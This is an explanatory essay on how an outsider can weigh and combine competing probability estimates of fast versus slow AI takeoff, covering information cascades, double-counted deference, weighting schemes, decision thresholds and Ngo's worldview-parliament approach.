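An outsider who has collected probabilities from several people still has to combine them. The usual method is to give each source a deference weight, which is its share of influence, so that the weights add up to 1, then multiply each probability by its weight and add the results. But ten people who repeat one theorist's opinion shouldn't get ten shares, so it makes sense to count the independent sources before choosing weights.

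### How one opinion becomes many

Suppose people take turns guessing whether takeoff will be fast or slow. Each has a private clue that points to the right answer two times in three, and each hears the earlier guesses but not the clues. If the first two people say "fast", the third should say it too, even if her own clue points to "slow", because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position, so a hundred people may end up agreeing although only the first two contributed any evidence. Economists call this an information cascade.

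With these figures, a cascade settles on the wrong answer one time in five. If a hundred people reported only their own clues, the majority would be wrong less than once in a thousand. Joining the cascade is still sensible for each follower, because she is right 80% of the time if she joins and only 67% if she trusts her own clue. The harm comes when someone later treats the hundred guesses as a hundred separate pieces of evidence.

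Something similar may have happened with AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will match or exceed human ability. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that people were treating each other's dates as independent when all their knowledge came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". In 2018, more than a dozen people told one commenter that AI would soon reach a certain capability, but hardly any could explain why, except that smart people they trusted believed it. He asked a couple of those smart people and traced the belief to Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right, but the dozen people's agreement added no evidence beyond his opinion.

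Another commenter on Clarke's post pointed out that technical reasons can disguise deference. A listener who hears an argument for a particular AI date may accept the date mainly because the speaker seems clever. The listener can't tell which counterarguments the speaker left out.

Partial deference also distorts an average. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) gives an example. Adam thinks a claim is 80% likely, and Beatrice and Charlie each think it is 40% likely, so the average is 53%. But suppose Beatrice hears Adam's figure first and moves halfway towards it, to 60%. Charlie then averages 80%, 60% and his own 40%, and gets 60%. He has counted Adam's view one and a half times and Beatrice's half a time. Charlie would have avoided the mistake if Beatrice had told him both her independent view (40%) and her all-things-considered view (60%), which includes her adjustment for Adam's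 opinion.

Deferring can also make a group slower to reach the right answer. A commenter on the forum version of *In defence of epistemic modesty* described an unpublished simulation in which people guess a cow's weight in turn, each combining their own observation with the crowd's average so far. The more they deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight.

Even people who never copy each other's conclusions may make the same mistakes because they have read the same arguments. If their errors are independent, averaging ten people's estimates makes the typical error about three times smaller. But if each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging n people's estimates is only as accurate as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten estimates are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and no number of estimates is equivalent to more than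 two. Nobody knows the correlation for people who write about takeoff, but it is unlikely to be small, since they have mostly read the same few debates.

### Whom people say they defer to

In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong answered a follow-up survey by Clarke, which asked whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. Clarke and McCaffary (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, reported that the two most common answers were Ajeya Cotra and the respondents' own independent views. Each came up at least twice as often as any answer besides these two. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named about twice as often as anyone further down. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

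Clarke and McCaffary then grouped people whose views depend on similar assumptions or arguments. They put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in one group, along with Cotra's Bio Anchors model. Yudkowsky and MIRI formed a second group, and Kokotajlo alone formed a third. Under this grouping, the five people respondents named most often count as about three sources.

The true number of sources may be smaller, because some of the people named less often probably defer to those named more often. Anyone could take the survey, and people with their own views may have been more willing to answer, or respondents may have overstated their independence. One respondent might call a view formed after half an hour with Bio Anchors independent, while another would call it deference. The survey also asked about dates, not how long takeoff will last. It does suggest that Christiano and Yudkowsky are separate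 sources.

### Deferring openly

Double counting is one of about ten dangers that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work at MIRI, listed in *Dangers of deference* in 2022. Another is that people copy an opinion without learning the details behind it. Someone who has copied a theorist's 80% probability of a fast takeoff won't know how far to lower it on learning that rival AI companies are close together in capability. People who plan to defer also have less reason to look for new information. Some guess a theorist's beliefs from what the theorist does, and end up copying beliefs the theorist never held. And if people defer to whoever has the most followers, an early lead in popularity keeps growing.

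Benson-Tilsen proposed remedies in *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025). People who defer should say so and name their source, so that critics can argue with the source directly. If they adjust a probability because of other people's opinions, they should publish the unadjusted figure too. "My own guess is 50%, but I mostly defer to Christiano, so I'm acting on 35%" is much more useful to a listener than "35%". They should also be able to say what would make them stop deferring, such as an expert repeatedly making plausible arguments that prove wrong. Benson-Tilsen also recommends keeping a record of how well a trusted person's judgements turn out.

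Sometimes a person can avoid deferring to a theorist by finding a weaker claim that is enough to make the decision. For example, someone who can't judge whether a takeoff will last a week or a year can still see that work on a law that takes three years to pass must start before the takeoff does.

This advice comes from experience, including years of mentoring newcomers, not from experiments. Naming sources would certainly prevent Charlie's mistake in Lewis's example. Benson-Tilsen and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about decision theory on LessWrong, disputed, among other things, whether it would also lead people to better choices.

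The dispute took place under Benson-Tilsen's *The problem of graceful deference* (2025). In 2016, Benson-Tilsen was working on decision theory, the study of rational choice. When people asked why, he gave them a technical justification. He now wishes he had first said "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that." He considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker about the danger that AI will destroy humanity. But he suspects that following Yudkowsky led people to put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build dangerous AI. He wrote that people could have avoided this while still deferring, as long as they said they were deferring.

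Dai thought newcomers shouldn't have deferred to Yudkowsky on strategy. He said Yudkowsky had tried to solve the problem with technology without worrying enough that this would inspire others to race. He also said Yudkowsky had thought a small team could win such a race while taking extra care over safety, and had focused on one kind of AI risk at the expense of others. Dai held Yudkowsky partly responsible for the excessive deference, because Yudkowsky wrote so confidently and didn't discourage it. Dai said all this had seemed obvious to him at the time and that he had written posts arguing it. He thought anyone planning to spend a career on AI safety could have become an expert on these questions first.

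Benson-Tilsen replied that each of those questions would take at least a career to master, so a young person starting out couldn't master them all. He added that he wasn't defending the deference, and that between about 2016 and 2019 he had told dozens of newcomers to stop trying so hard to defer. His point was that deferring had gone badly even though people had chosen the best person to defer to. Dai then distinguished explaining the background to a strategic problem from choosing a strategy. He thought Yudkowsky was good at explaining but that people had trusted him too much to choose. Benson-Tilsen answered that being good at explaining the background is strong evidence of being good at strategy.

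If everyone had admitted to deferring, an observer could have seen that the many people doing technical research were relying on one man's judgement. But they could have gone on doing the same research, so openness would have corrected the count of independent opinions without necessarily correcting the strategy. Using Dai's distinction, a newcomer can give Yudkowsky a lot of weight on which problems exist and less on which plan to follow. A newcomer can also doubt that a small, unusually careful team will beat the rest of the world without spending a career on the question, even though Benson-Tilsen is right that nobody can check everything.

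### Three sets of weights

In an invented example, a fast-takeoff theorist puts the probability of a fast takeoff at 80%, a slow-takeoff theorist at 10%, and a forecasting panel at 20%. An outsider is considering a precaution that costs 30 units and prevents a loss of 100 units if takeoff is fast. The precaution is worth taking if the chance of a fast takeoff is above 30%.

| How the outsider sets the weights | Fast theorist | Slow theorist | Panel | Combined probability | Take the precaution? |
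|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 37% | Yes |
| By scored record | 10% | 10% | 80% | 25% | No |
| By argument | 45% | 45% | 10% | 42.5% | Yes |

All three rows use the same three opinions, so the choice of weights alone decides whether the outsider takes the precaution.

Lewis is the strongest defender of equal weights. He supports a demanding form of epistemic modesty, in which people give their own conviction no more weight than that of any one equally competent person. Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have discussed all the evidence, but Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice only 40%. Someone who knows nothing about trees would do best to average the two and say 60%. If the tree is an oak, that person's squared error is 0.16, while Adam's and Beatrice's average 0.20. If it isn't, the figures are 0.36 and 0.40.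 Lewis argues that Adam should also say 60%, because he has no more reason than a stranger would to think that he is right and Beatrice is wrong.

Yudkowsky objects that this kind of modesty makes people ignore what they know about themselves. For example, people who are dreaming usually think they are awake. If a third of the moments when people think they are awake are dreams, someone who considered only that fraction would have to put a 33% chance on being asleep. An awake person has better evidence, even though a dreamer couldn't use it. Yudkowsky thinks someone who has studied common errors of reasoning and practised avoiding them can likewise expect to do better than average, even if a crank would claim the same. He also notes that modest people don't adopt the majority's belief in God, so they must be using their own judgement somewhere.

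Lewis accepts that modesty has to start from some judgement about who is competent. He gives the existence of God about a 10% chance, partly because believers mostly don't form their views independently. Yudkowsky does defer to particular people. He once spent two months writing a lesson that his colleague Anna Salamon had advised against, and it failed. After that he hesitated to disagree with her once she had heard his reasons. Both men weigh opinions by what they know about the people who hold them, and they differ mainly over how much someone may trust their own judgement.

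Most outsiders have no record of judging takeoff well and no special training, so even given Yudkowsky's objection, they have little reason to count their own view more than once. But the objection weakens the case for treating all sources equally when an outsider knows something relevant about those sources.

An equal-weight average also depends on who is on the list. If the outsider adds a second slow-takeoff theorist who also says 10%, the average falls from 37% to exactly 30%, and the precaution only breaks even. Lewis discusses the related problem of deciding which experts are relevant. In the early 1940s, experts on explosives would probably have said that vastly more powerful explosives weren't coming, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said they were. For takeoff, the relevant experts might be machine learning researchers, economists or forecasters. When experts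 disagree and nobody can tell which group is better placed to judge, Lewis advises having little confidence in any answer.

Weighting by scored record is justified only if the panel's accuracy on other subjects carries over to takeoff, and there is little evidence that it does. Cooke's classical model could supply proper weights only if the panel and both theorists had answered the same test questions. The panel may also have already taken the theorists' views into account. If its members would have said 30% on their own and moved halfway to the slow theorist's 10%, the outsider should use 30% as the panel's forecast, which raises the equal-weight average from 37% to 40%.

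Weighting by argument gives the two theorists most of the influence because they have thought about takeoff for far longer than the panel has, and gives them equal shares because neither has clearly won the argument. An outsider who finds one case more convincing can shift some weight towards it. But if a theorist's essay has raised the outsider's own estimate from 20% to 50%, the outsider should not both average in that 50% and give the theorist extra weight, because that would count the essay twice.

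### Where the decision flips

The outsider doesn't need exact weights, only to know which weights would change the decision. Call the fast theorist's weight f, and the average of the other sources' probabilities r. The combined probability is 80f + r(1 − f), and it reaches 30% when

f = (30 − r)/(80 − r).

If the slow theorist and the panel share the remaining weight equally, r is 15 and the decision flips when f is 23%. If all the remaining weight goes to the slow theorist, it flips at 29%, and if it all goes to the panel, at 17%. So the precaution is worth taking if the fast theorist deserves more than 29% of the weight and not worth taking if she deserves less than 17%, however the rest is divided. An outsider who would give her about a third, or only a tenth, can therefore decide without working out how to divide the rest.

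The same calculation works for the panel. If the two theorists split the remaining weight equally, the combined probability falls from 45% to 20% as the panel's weight rises from 0 to 1, and it reaches 30% when that weight is 0.6.

The outsider should also check how the answer changes with the theorists' probabilities. With equal weights, it drops to 30% if the fast theorist's figure is 60% instead of 80%. If she has only called a fast takeoff "likely", and the outsider reads that as 55% to 85%, the combined figure ranges from 28% to 38%, which doesn't settle the decision. The outsider should trust a theorist only slightly less for refusing to give any figure, but then has to try a still wider range.

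Some forecasters average the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities. In this example, that gives 32%, 23% and 38%, which lead to the same three decisions. If any decision had changed, the outsider would have known that the choice was close and that the averaging method therefore didn't matter much.

A wrong choice also does less harm when the decision is close. If the right figure is 37%, refusing the precaution gives up an expected gain of about 7 units. If it is 25%, taking the precaution has an expected loss of 5. With the widest disagreement in the table, between 25% and 42.5%, the outsider can lose at most 12.5 units by choosing wrongly, so choosing the weights isn't worth 20 units of time.

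### Combining advice instead of probabilities

Richard Ngo thinks averaging probabilities is often the wrong approach. In *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022), he suggests working out what each worldview would recommend and then looking for a compromise. He uses "worldview" to mean a set of beliefs that can produce answers on its own, such as a scientific theory or one person's overall outlook.

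One of his reasons is that averaging can produce a conclusion that nobody holds. In his example, one worldview implies that a student will probably get into MIT and regret going, while another implies that the student would be happy there but will almost certainly not get in. Applying is a poor idea on both worldviews, but averaging their answers about admission and happiness separately makes it look fairly promising.

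The same can happen with takeoff. Suppose one theorist thinks a fast takeoff has an 80% chance of happening, and that a safety project would have a 10% chance of working if it did. The other puts these chances at 10% and 80%. Each thinks there is an 8% chance that the project will be needed and will work. An outsider who first averages their answers to each question gets 45% for both, and multiplying these gives about 20%. To avoid this, the outsider can ask each theorist for the combined figure, or ask whether to fund the project.

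Ngo pictures the compromise as a parliament in which each worldview gets votes in proportion to how useful its advice seems. Its delegates use those votes on the decisions they care about most. Delegates for fast takeoff might use theirs to support technical research, and delegates for slow takeoff might use theirs to support building relations with governments. Each side can then get much of what it wants. A side with half the budget can usually achieve more than half of what it would with all of it, because it funds its best projects first.

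Ngo admits several difficulties. If one worldview implies turning left and the other implies turning right, there may be no compromise. A theorist's advice is harder to check than the theorist's predictions, because people follow only some of the advice and never see how the rest would have worked. Delegates would also need to understand one another well to bargain properly, although the method is meant for people who can't merge the views. Ngo answers that real decisions usually offer more than two options, and that most people know intuitively how to reach a fair compromise.

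### The dispute between Ngo and Shah

A month before publishing that essay, Ngo had argued about the idea with Rohin Shah in the comments on Garfinkel's post about Yudkowsky. Both thought Yudkowsky was overconfident. Ngo proposed correcting for this but still giving Yudkowsky's worldview substantial weight, and he tried to show that the size of the correction hardly mattered.

His example was a grant to an organisation whose value depends mostly on whether Yudkowsky is right about a few key claims. He supposed that Yudkowsky thought this 90% likely, while he himself thought it 10% likely. Someone who gives Yudkowsky no special weight uses 0.1. Someone who halves Yudkowsky's figure, gives it 30% of the weight, and gives the other 70% to researchers who agree with Ngo gets

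0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205.

The organisation then looks about twice as valuable. Ngo considered a factor of two small compared with the other uncertainties in AI safety grantmaking.

Shah called this a "crazy way to do cost-effectiveness analyses". If one person is 70% sure that a deworming charity's supporters are right and another is 50% sure, the same method would make their estimates of its value differ by a factor of only 1.4. But people can disagree by far more than that about how much good an action does. Shah had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky thought he could reduce the danger from AI by about ten percentage points if he had more energy and better management skills, while the rest of the field, fully funded, could reduce it by only 0.01 points. That would make helping Yudkowsky a thousand times as valuable as all the other work. Shah thought it was ten to a hundred times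 less valuable than the other work, so the two estimates differed by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. Ngo doubted Yudkowsky had ever claimed so much, and Shah acknowledged the reports could be wrong.

Shah's objection to the calculation holds whether or not the reports were accurate. The 0.205 is only the probability that certain claims are true. It doesn't include how much good the organisation would do if they were, and multiplying the probability by that amount could change the result enormously.

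Ngo's parliament handles extreme estimates better than averaging does. When someone averages estimates of value, one extreme estimate can outweigh all the others. If a theorist with 1% of the weight says that one project is 100,000 times better than the alternatives, the average makes it look about a thousand times better, and all the money goes to it. In the parliament, that theorist's worldview controls only 1% of the budget, however large the estimate is. Ngo regarded this as an advantage of his method.

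Shah agreed this was a reasonable way to defer, but said the weights would still matter. Lowering a worldview's share from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of the budget. Ngo said the weights should ideally reflect how well a person's past advice would have worked for someone in the outsider's position, and that predictions are only a substitute for this. Shah accepted this in principle but thought it very hard to measure, because people state many more beliefs than recommendations.

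The effect of overconfidence depends on the decision. In the earlier example, halving the fast theorist's 80% lowers the equal-weight average from 37% to 23%, and the outsider no longer takes the precaution. But if the same theorist controls a third of a research budget, she might choose the same projects whether she puts the probability of a fast takeoff at 40% or 80%.

### One choice, a budget or a career

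An outsider facing a single yes-or-no choice about a precaution has to combine probabilities somehow, because the precaution can't be split. Calculating where the decision flips is most useful here. It also helps to look for a smaller version of the precaution or a way to wait. If half the precaution gives more than half the protection, the choice becomes how to divide a budget.

Ngo's method suits dividing a budget. With $90,000 and equal weights, the outsider could spend $30,000 according to each of the two theorists' views and $30,000 according to the panel's. A small error in the weights would then move a little money instead of reversing the whole decision. But dividing a budget fails when two projects cancel out. One commenter on Garfinkel's post noted that in AI safety some people try to increase the same thing that others try to decrease. If half the money goes to speeding up a technology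 and half to slowing it down, most of it is probably wasted. The outsider should look first for projects that aren't harmful according to any of the three views.

A career is harder to divide, and personal fit may matter more than the weights. Suppose technical research is valuable only if takeoff is fast, government work is valuable only if it is slow, and the two are equally valuable when needed. At a 25% chance of a fast takeoff, someone should choose research only if they would be at least three times as good at it as at government work (0.75/0.25). At 42.5%, about 1.35 times as good is enough. Under all three sets of weights, someone four times as good at research should choose it, and someone equally good at both should choose government work. The weights matter only for people in between, and most of them could start by learning skills that both kinds of work need.

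How much someone should defer also depends on their role. A comment under Cotton-Barratt's essay on deferring distinguishes decision-makers, experts and explorers. Someone making a high-stakes decision should use all the available evidence, including other people's opinions. An expert whom others rely on should keep an independent view and adjust it slowly, because otherwise people who defer to several experts will count some opinions twice. An explorer can risk being wrong more often to find ideas that everyone else has missed. A grant-maker choosing between Yudkowsky's and Christiano's priorities therefore has good reason to defer, while a researcher hoping to settle their disagreement has much less reason to.

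People can work on somebody else's plan without believing in it. Cotton-Barratt distinguishes deferring to someone because they know better from deferring because they are in charge. An employee can help an organisation prepare for a fast takeoff while privately thinking a slow one more likely. Cotton-Barratt thinks this is healthier than pressing employees to share the leaders' beliefs.

### Signs that deference has gone wrong

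Benson-Tilsen suggests that people may be deferring without realising it if they can't recall the arguments for a belief or say what would change their mind. They may also feel nervous about saying the opposite, or feel superior to newcomers who haven't heard what everyone else knows. These signs are easy to notice in oneself, and they are a reason to find out where the belief came from, though they don't prove it wrong.

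Other signs only show up when somebody traces opinions back to their sources. An outsider who thought five people had independently predicted a fast takeoff may find that four of them were repeating the fifth. If a group keeps growing more confident without new evidence or arguments, its members are probably counting one another's opinions as evidence. It is also a bad sign if a theorist makes a serious mistake and followers don't consider changing how much weight they give the theorist. Someone who spends three years at an organisation that plans for a fast takeoff can also come to believe in one without ever examining the case for it.

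People can also err by moving away from the views of someone they distrust. A commenter on Clarke's post warned that when a well-known sceptic such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says current methods can't lead to general AI, people who distrust him may become more confident that it is near. His claim would be evidence for the opposite view only if he were wrong more often than chance.

Borrowed opinions can also be out of date. Cotton-Barratt points out that when the original thinkers change their minds, people at the end of a long chain take time to find out. Christiano, for instance, gave a fast takeoff a one in three chance before the olympiad result, so anyone still giving weight to that estimate should check what he thinks now.
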